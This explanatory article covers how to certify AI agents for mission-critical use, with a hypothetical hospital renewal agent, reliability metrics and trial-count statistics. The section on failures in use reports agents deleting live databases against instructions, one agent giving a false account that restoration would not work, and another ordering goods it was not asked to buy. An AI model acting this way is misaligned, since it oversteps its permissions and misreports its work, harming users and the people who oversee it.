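# Certifying the performance of AI agents before deployment in mission-critical work

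## What a performance guarantee for an AI agent means

Certifying an AI agent means deciding formally, on evidence, that the agent is fit for a stated use. An agent is a language model together with the software and tools that let it carry out tasks in several steps. The model takes in and produces text. The software runs some of that text as commands against a database, a web browser or a mail server, then feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next command. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn) and lists the parts that surround the model, including memory, tools with their permissions, checks on actions as they happen, and a channel through which a person can approve a step or take over. Changing any of these parts can change how the agent behaves, so a certificate covers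 one configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and settings that were tested.

Work is mission-critical when its failure stops an organization from doing what it exists to do, or causes harm that is hard to undo. For certification, who catches an agent's mistakes matters at least as much as whether the work is mission-critical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) contrasts agents whose output a person reviews before it takes effect with agents whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but is probably unacceptable if its output is the final action.

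The running example here is a hypothetical hospital that wants an agent to handle 1,000 prescription renewals a day. The agent reads the request and the patient's record, checks the dose and the patient's other medicines, and either issues the renewal or passes it to a pharmacist. The hospital will accept at most one harmful error in 10,000 renewals. At this volume, that limit allows an average of one harmful error every ten days, or about 36 a year.

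### An average score and a guarantee

Most published figures about agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed, usually public sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare agents. The result is usually an average, such as 87% of tasks solved. Certifiers need a guarantee, which is a limit on the probability of failure under stated conditions. For the hospital, the guarantee would be roughly that the probability of a harmful error is at most 1 in 10,000 for this configuration, on renewals drawn from the mix the hospital receives. It would also state that the method used to calculate that limit gives a wrong one at most 5% of the time.

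A performance guarantee for an AI agent puts an upper limit on its failure rate on tasks it has not yet attempted, and it must specify which tasks those are. The limit is the highest failure rate that the evidence leaves open, whereas the average failure rate on tasks already tried is closer to a best guess. An agent with a guarantee can still fail, and the guarantee itself can be wrong.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Two agents can both succeed on 90% of runs, where a run is one attempt at one task, but fail in different ways. The first always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. The second has a 10% chance of failing on each run, whatever the task. The first agent would succeed five times in a row on 90% of tasks, and the second on about 59% (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). The first is much easier to make safe, because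 the hospital can find the kind of renewal it gets wrong and send those to a pharmacist. The second fails equally often on every kind of renewal, so there is no particular kind to send. An average also doesn't measure severity, since a misspelled street name and a tenfold overdose may each count as one failed task.

The Remote Labor Index shows both the strengths and the limits of a good benchmark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic announced its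 model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The results table on the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists the model at 41.3% and the next best model at 21.3%.

That is a very large gain in thirteen months, though perhaps not all of it came from better models. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, reports that by July 2026 the people running the index had added a second agent that inspects each piece of work like a demanding client and sends it back for repair. They had also allowed one model $150 per project and the others $50. Because the configuration changed along with the model, the two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from each.

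The 41.3% gives the hospital little evidence that an agent would succeed or fail at renewing prescriptions, because nothing in the index resembles that task and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with people. The remaining 58.7% includes both dull design work and unusable files. Even on ordinary office work, a model can score high on benchmarks without performing dependably. The research group Epoch AI tried leading models on tasks its own staff do regularly, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including the top two on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

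### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

An agent can complete a task one day and fail at the identical task the next, partly because some randomness is built in by design. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time.

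Rabanser and colleagues ran each test task five times, at temperature zero wherever the developer let them set it, and agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it again. They attribute the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In double precision, for example, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users together in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the chips may add numbers in a different order from one batch to the next. Usually this has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

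In a chat, a diverging token might change the wording of the answer. In an agent, the token may be part of a search query or a command, which leads the agent to open a different record and continue from there. Errors also add up over long tasks. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of going right and errors can't be corrected, the whole task goes right only about 82% of the time. The agent's environment varies too. A tool may time out, a colleague may edit the record, or a patient may phrase the same request differently.

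Removing the randomness would make the agent's faults easier to reproduce and fix, but it would not ensure a low failure rate. An agent that always gives the same answer to the same input may always give the wrong one to patients with a particular allergy. No two renewals are exactly alike, so the hospital would still need to know how often the agent fails across the full range of them.

### Failures in use

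In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that he had already declared a freeze on all changes. According to the agent's output, restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin then restored it by hand. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

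The same year, a columnist for The Washington Post asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He wanted only a search, but Operator ordered the eggs and they arrived at his door. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A certifier would need a failure rate instead of the word "occasionally".

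A more recent case, known mainly from the founder's account, involves PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In the spring of 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single call to the cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the resulting outage at 30 hours. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment and had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked. The provider later restored the data, TechRound reported.

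In both database cases, only the agent's instructions prohibited the act, and the agent held working credentials to carry it out. Nobody had measured how much the instructions lowered the probability of the act. That can't be worked out from the incidents either, because none of these accounts includes a count of the runs that went well. Replit's agent might delete a live database once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million. The decision to deploy would depend on which rate is right, and the incident alone doesn't show that.

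### The numbers that older fields use

Aviation and industrial safety have long used numerical limits for acceptable failure. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's system safety guidance for large aircraft, each failure condition that would be catastrophic should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Regulators based this target on rough arithmetic. Experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to aircraft systems, which gives one system-related accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed some 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, so they divided that rate by 100 to get one in a billion for each condition.

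IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is an action such as closing a valve when pressure rises too high. The standard uses one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year and another for functions that act more often or all the time.

| Level | Acts at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
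|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These bands are easy to misquote. For example, Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵. That is the strict end of the per-demand band, and a function qualifies if its failure probability is below 10⁻⁴.

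Mixing up the two scales is a worse mistake. The hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 per renewal sits on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the first column, and a salesman might advertise it that way. But the agent acts 1,000 times a day, about 42 times an hour around the clock, so the same limit allows roughly 0.004 harmful errors per hour, about 400 times more than SIL 1 permits in the second column. The comparison is loose, since the standard grades single safety functions and not whole jobs, but it shows that a failure rate means little without its unit, such as per renewal or per hour.

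Another reason to be careful in borrowing these figures is that they are mainly limits on random hardware failures. For software mistakes, both fields rely largely on prescribed methods of development and checking, which become stricter as the stakes rise, and do not expect anyone to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. An agent does not fit this division well because it is software, but its failures look random from outside and a tester can count them.

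### Testing, proving and limiting

The first way to gain assurance about an agent is to count its failures. The hospital runs the whole configuration on many renewals and uses the results to compute an upper limit on the failure rate. The count covers failures from every cause, including causes nobody thought of, provided they occur in the test tasks and the graders notice them. This method requires many test runs when the tolerated rate is low, and the result no longer applies if the configuration or the mix of renewals changes.

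Engineers can mathematically prove that some parts of an AI agent meet a specification. For example, they could write a small conventional program that compares each dose with a table of maximum doses, and prove that no renewal above the listed maximum can reach the pharmacy. Such a proof covers all inputs, including those no tester would try, but it covers only what the engineers specified. The table may contain an error, and a permitted dose can still go to the wrong patient. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model reads a doctor's note correctly, in part because nobody can state "correctly" as a formula.

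Limits on what the agent can do apply regardless of the model's output. The hospital can withhold the credentials for controlled drugs, require a pharmacist's approval above a certain risk, or keep the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment from which its actions cannot reach live systems. Replit's separation of databases is one such limit. Rabanser and colleagues use a classical formula in which risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Testing estimates the probability, and limits can reduce both the probability and the severity. But limits also make the agent less useful, since an agent that needs approval for everything saves little work. They also have to be engineered, and someone has to test that they hold. A serious case for the hospital's agent would probably use all of these methods, with proofs and limits for the worst errors and testing for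 the rest.

Certification follows a fairly fixed order. The certifier and the hospital first write down the claim, which specifies the agent's configuration, its tasks, what counts as a failure and how rare failures must be. They work out how many trials the claim needs, then choose the test tasks and decide who or what will grade them. The developer improves the agent offline, in a simulator built to resemble the hospital, and freezes it before the final test. Someone checks that passing in the simulator predicts passing in the hospital. Rare and severe errors get separate treatment because ordinary trials are unlikely to reveal them. The hospital then releases the agent in stages, monitors it, and tests it again when anything important changes. Finally, the developer assembles the evidence, in whatever form current rules require, into a written argument that a certifier can try to refute.

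## Writing down the claim to be tested

Nobody can test the claim "the agent is reliable", because no result would prove it false. Software engineers define reliability more strictly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the American National Standards Institute's definition, which is the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. For software that acts on request, such as the hospital's renewal agent, engineers can count requests instead of hours.

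Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition fits AI agents yet, because it presupposes an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of tasks and a bounded set of operating conditions. In their view, agents have none of these. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody foresaw, and its surroundings keep changing. The argument is strong for a general assistant that anyone can ask for anything. A hospital that wants one job done is better placed, since it can decide what counts as a failure, which requests the agent receives and how it works. Writing the claim mostly means making those decisions before any test result can influence them.

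### The six parts

A testable claim specifies the configuration, the task population (the tasks the agent will meet in use, weighted by how often each occurs), which failures count and how severe they are, the maximum failure rate, the confidence level, and the conditions of use. The hospital's claim could read as follows (both the hospital and the wording are invented):

> Renewal agent 3.2, with the model version, instructions, tools, memory and settings listed in Annex A, makes a harmful error on at most 1 in 10,000 renewal requests from the mix that the hospital's outpatient clinics receive, at 95% confidence. A harmful error is one that could injure a patient if nobody caught it. This claim applies only when the agent starts each request with an empty memory, has no access to controlled drugs, and can pass any request to a pharmacist who will answer within four hours.

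The annex has to cover the ordinary software as well as the model. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard where Rabanser and colleagues publish their scores, reports that their agent software once failed every task involving an Excel file because of one missing import.

The task population matters because the same agent can have different failure rates in different places. Suppose the agent makes a harmful error on 1 in 100,000 simple renewals and on 1 in 1,000 renewals for patients who take many other medicines. If 5% of requests are for these patients, the overall rate is about 1 in 17,000 and the claim holds. If the hospital opens a clinic for elderly patients and that share rises to 10%, the rate becomes about 1 in 9,200 and the claim is false, even though the agent has not changed.

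Failures need sorting by severity because a single count can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and an unreliable one can be safe if its frequent failures are harmless. The hospital would therefore set a limit for each class of failure.

| Class (invented) | Definition | Limit per request |
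|---|---|---|
| Harmful error | Could injure a patient if nobody caught it, such as a tenfold dose, another patient's medicine, or an essential medicine neither issued nor passed on within a day | 1 in 10,000 |
| Correctable error | Someone has to fix it, but no patient is at risk, such as a renewal sent to the wrong pharmacy | 1 in 200 |
| Needless referral | The agent passes on a renewal it should have issued | 1 in 10 |

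Without the last row, an agent could meet the other limits by sending every request to a pharmacist. The definition of a harmful error says "could injure" because whether a wrong dose hurts anyone depends partly on whether the patient notices, and the hospital doesn't want its failure count to depend on luck. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar example, in which an airline agent skips the identity check and the caller happens to be the account holder. The mistake does no harm in that case, but an impostor could have gotten through the same way.

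The maximum rate needs a unit. "1 in 10,000 requests" and "1 in 10,000 renewals issued" are different limits, and if the agent passes half its requests to pharmacists, the first allows twice as many harmful errors as the second. Converting the rate into a probability of getting through a period without failure also helps, a step that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find missing from earlier statistical work on language models. At exactly 1 in 10,000, and if errors are independent, the hospital has a 90% chance of a day without a harmful error but only a 5% chance of a 30-day month without one. The hospital board should see the monthly figure before it signs, because it may read "1 in 10,000" as "practically never".

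The confidence level limits how often the test method may give a wrong answer, and it largely determines how many test runs the hospital needs.

Conditions of use are everything else that has to stay true for the result to apply. They include an empty memory because the statistical method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treats tasks as independent draws, which they consider reasonable only when each task starts in a fresh session. They warn that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need different methods. An empty memory may not be enough for the hospital. If the agent writes a wrong allergy into a patient's record, it will read that error at the next renewal, so the conditions should probably also bar it from editing the parts of the record it relies on.

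### Repeating the same task

Benchmark reports often use three measures of success with similar names. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

The two agents from the previous section illustrate the difference. Both succeed on 90% of runs, but one, which we can call erratic, has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other, which we can call patchy, always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

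| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Patchy agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If an agent averages 90% and its runs at a task are independent, its pass^8 is between these extremes of 43% and 90%. The closer its pass^8 is to 90%, the more its failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

The erratic agent suits work in which bad attempts do no damage and good ones are easy to recognize, such as writing code against a thorough set of automatic tests, where three attempts give it a 99.9% chance of passing at least once. Extra attempts wouldn't help the patchy agent. It suits unattended work, as long as someone can tell in advance which tasks it can't do and send them elsewhere; otherwise it will fail the same patients every month.

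Neither agent is currently fit for the hospital, because both fail on 10% of requests and the hospital can't issue a prescription three times and keep the best one. Pass^k shows how failures are spread across tasks, which helps in deciding how to fix them, but the claim sets a limit on how often they happen. To test it, the hospital needs pass@1 on its own task population, with failures counted by severity.

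If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, squaring 0.8 gives an estimate of 64% for pass^2, but this method gives slightly too high a figure on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible pairs of runs in which both succeeded, which here is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

Pass^k entered agent testing with τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. *Build for reliability*, a post in the newsletter The Working Prototype, reports that the best agents at the time succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of retail tasks. The post criticizes developers for all reporting pass@k and hardly ever pass^k. Pass@k is the wrong number to advertise for an agent that gets one attempt with each customer.

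### Twelve measures of reliability

Repetition is only one way to expose an unreliable agent. Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures along four dimensions, which they drew from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request.
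- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how badly.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they used the 26 of 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. In these tasks, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers paraphrased each task five ways, altered data formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of hitting a fault. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

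All twelve scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges in the table come from the Princeton dashboard and use each agent's average score across the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Formula | Lowest to highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs at a task that succeeded | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency: mix of actions | 1 − average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' mixes of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
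| Consistency: order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency: resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness: tool faults | success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
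| Robustness: changed formats | the same ratio with altered data and tool formats | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Robustness: rephrasing | the same ratio with paraphrased requests | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability: calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among tasks with similar confidence | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Predictability: discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success | 0.54 to 0.75 |
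| Predictability: Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety: compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Safety: harm | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 0.39 to 0.88 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

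These figures follow the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency by scoring a task 0 if its five runs disagreed at all. The corrected formula gives a task 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which people may still quote. Because of the error, those percentages are in effect the share of tasks on which every run agreed.

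### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steeply. On the dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but average overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. I would not rely heavily on that comparison, because the scales differ.

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so frequent failure raises a weak agent's consistency score. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, answered 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of all 15 agents, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

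Consistency depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 for outcome consistency on the airline tasks and 0.60 on GAIA. Its pass^k on the airline tasks can be roughly estimated from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which gives an accuracy of 79.5%, or 62 successes in 78 runs. That suggests three runs on each of the 26 tasks. The paper used five runs per task, which would make 130 runs, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. The consistency score then implies that the agent had mixed results on 5 tasks and solved 18 or 19 every time. Its pass^3, the share of tasks it solved on all three runs, was therefore around 70%, about ten points below its average accuracy.

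Agents were better at repeating the same mix of actions than at repeating their order. This may not matter for the hospital, since checking allergies before or after checking the dose is usually harmless. The order matters if an auditor has to follow the agent's steps, or if the agent sometimes issues a renewal before finishing its checks.

Most agents coped well with tool faults, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls would end in a fault the agent has to handle. Rephrased requests, which imitated real users' typos, abbreviations and missing words, caused more trouble. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its normal success rate.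 Patients and clinic staff also write like this, so the hospital's test requests should include their actual wording.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, but discrimination improved only on the airline tasks. This is a problem for the hospital, which wants the agent to pass doubtful renewals to a pharmacist. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, but Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists its discrimination as 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. A pharmacist who reviewed only its least confident answers would catch few more errors than one who reviewed the same number at random.

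An agent with this weakness can still get a high Brier score, because the score rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds 79.5% of the time and always states 79.5% confidence gives no warning about any particular task, yet it scores 0.837, close to GPT-5.5's 0.844 on the airline tasks.

Newer models broke far fewer rules. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had a violation in 64% of cases, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Greater accuracy didn't always mean fewer violations, though. GPT-5.2, an earlier and less accurate OpenAI model, was right 60.3% of the time and had violations in 5.1% of cases, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The difference between 5.1% and 6.4% probably amounts to a single run, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 is less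 safe, but it shows no improvement either.

All these results come from two benchmarks, one agent design for each, and models that newer ones have since outperformed. The violation counts also depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores. They do this because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look excellent on average.

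GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about one airline task in 16, yet its safety score is 0.96. Including that score in the average with the other three dimensions would raise its overall result from 0.89 to 0.90.

Scoring safety separately solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself a kind of average. It equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity. An agent that does the worst possible thing in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The hospital would not treat those two agents as equal, so its claim sets a limit for each class of error.

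### Would a more capable agent make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need a separate measure of reliability, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. They consider this practically irrelevant, since current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the patchy agent and the erratic one. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and then do poorly when users phrase their requests differently.

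The reply works for agents that succeed 80% of the time. The objection is stronger for a narrow job like prescription renewals, where an agent might succeed 99.9% of the time, because consistency scores are then all close to 1. An agent that fails on 1 in 1,000 runs of every task has an outcome consistency of about 0.996, and one that fails on 1 in 100,000 has 0.99996. If those failures were harmful, the hospital would have to reject the first agent but could accept the second, and a few runs of 26 or 165 tasks would not be enough to tell them apart. At that level the twelve measures still help find faults during development, but the decision to certify depends on the failure rate itself.

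### Signs of a badly written claim

The quickest way to check a claim is to give it to two people who had no part in writing it, along with the records of 50 runs, and ask each to count the failures. If their counts differ, the definition of failure needs work. Disagreement about severity is a common cause. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and to put exposure of personal data in that range, but their harm score counts the same range as medium and gives it half weight. Either choice is defensible, but if an agent's worst failure was exposing personal data, the choice of scale would determine whether it met a claim of "no high-severity failures".

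If the claim leaves out severity, the developer can improve the agent's score by fixing many trivial errors and leaving the few dangerous ones.

One way to check whether a claim defines its task population is to ask where the next test case should come from. If the answer is "any typical renewal", the measured failure rate will depend on who picks the cases. A developer will tend to choose clean requests with complete records, perhaps without meaning to. Under the hospital's version, a tester can draw cases at random from the log of requests that its clinics keep.

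People tend to notice that a claim omits a condition of use only after a failure. The developer may then say that the records system was slow that day, or that the pharmacist took six hours to answer, and that the claim was never meant to cover this. Each excuse may be fair, but if the parties can add conditions afterwards, they can keep any failure from counting against the claim.

A claim may also contain a precise number that isn't a failure rate. GPT-5.5's overall reliability score on the airline tasks is 0.89, and a salesman could easily present that as "89% reliable". The score is an average of a consistency score, a robustness ratio and a Brier score, and it isn't the probability of any event. A hospital that wrote "reliability of at least 0.89" into a contract could not work out from that figure how many patients might receive the wrong dose.

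## Working out how many trials the claim needs

The hospital's claim allows at most 1 harmful error in 10,000 requests, at 95% confidence. These two numbers determine the minimum number of trials. Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from the task population and runs the agent once on each. If the agent's true rate of harmful errors is p, the probability that all n runs are free of them is (1 − p)^n. An agent exactly at the limit has a 90% chance of handling a day's 1,000 requests without a harmful error, so 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence. It would complete 29,956 runs without a harmful error only 5% of the time, so the test needs at least that many.

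The hospital could therefore approve the agent only if it completes 29,956 runs with no harmful error. An agent worse than the limit would then have less than a 5% chance of approval, which is what 95% confidence means here. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the failure-free rule:

> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, the number of clean runs needed is very close to 3 ÷ p, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the hospital would need 46,050.

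| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

The same arithmetic applies to limits on failures per hour. Demonstrating aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of operation.

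The rule also works in reverse, so after n clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study would rule out only failure rates above 11%, and a perfect score on all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would rule out only rates above 1.2%.

For the hospital, 29,956 requests is about a month's work. If each run takes three minutes, one copy of the agent would finish in 62 days and a hundred copies in 15 hours. Checking the results would take longer, about 1,000 hours for a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each. The limits on lesser errors require no extra runs, because the same runs can test all three limits. The limit of 1 in 200 would need only 598 clean runs, and the limit of 1 in 10 would need 29.

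### If the agent fails during the test

As the table shows, the hospital can allow one harmful error if it runs 47,437 requests, or two if it runs 62,956, but it has to choose how many errors to allow before it starts. If it plans for none and then extends the test to 47,437 requests after seeing one, an agent exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of approval rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the hospital is willing to extend the test again after a second error, the probability rises to 9.4%.

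Repairing the agent after a failure resets the count of clean runs to zero, because the repaired agent is a new configuration.

The test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it often rejects good agents. An agent that fails on 1 request in 100,000, a tenth of the failure rate the hospital allows, would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. It would pass 92% of the time if the test allowed one failure, and 97% if it allowed two. A developer who is confident in the agent should probably choose one of these longer tests.

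### More runs are not more tasks

All these figures assume that every run is on a separate request. If a hospital has only 300 graded test renewals, it could run the agent 100 times on each and report 30,000 clean runs. That count would be valid for the erratic agent described earlier, whose chance of failure is the same on every task. But the patchy agent fails the same tasks every time, so repeating a renewal adds no information. For that agent, the hospital would have tested only 300 renewals, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000.

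Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for cases between these extremes. If a tester runs an agent N times on each of M tasks, the variance of its average success rate is:

> (τ² + s² ÷ N) ÷ M

τ² is the variance of the success probability across tasks, and s² is the variance of a single run's result on a given task, averaged over tasks. The square root of the expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Extra runs per task reduce only the s² term, while extra tasks reduce both terms.

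Take an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs. For the erratic agent τ² would be 0, and for the patchy agent it would be 0.09, the highest value possible at that success rate. With τ² at 0.06, s² is 0.03, and the formula gives these results:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.4 points |
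| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

The 1,000 runs on 100 tasks give only about as much precision as 143 runs on separate tasks. Treating them as runs on 1,000 separate tasks would make the result look much more precise than it is. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs on each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 points when they accounted for which runs shared a task, and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 runs as independent.

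Real agents seem to be closer to the patchy kind. METR, a research organization, has run AI agents repeatedly on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeated runs and pass^k are still useful during development, but for the final test the hospital should grade as many different requests as it can, with one run of the agent on each.

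Different requests can also be related. Forty renewals may come from the same patient, or a test designer may have generated them from one template. A slow records system can cause a burst of failures on consecutive requests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) handles such bursts by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed. The assessor then has to state how likely the runs are to be related, which is hard to know.

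Standard errors are also useless when failures are so rare that the test finds none. The usual estimate of the standard error is then exactly zero, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, but the true failure rate may not be. The failure-free rule covers this case.

### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible test could establish the failure rates that aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

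Butler and Finelli did find an exception. Testing becomes manageable if a system receives few requests and each test runs quickly. At one request a day and a tenth of a second per test, the same requirement would take 1.32 years of testing. They did not pursue this case because a flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second. The hospital's agent is much closer to the exception. It handles about 42 requests an hour, many copies can run at once, and its limit is far less strict than one in a billion. But they also warned that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than the run itself, and the pharmacist's 1,000 hours are an example of this.

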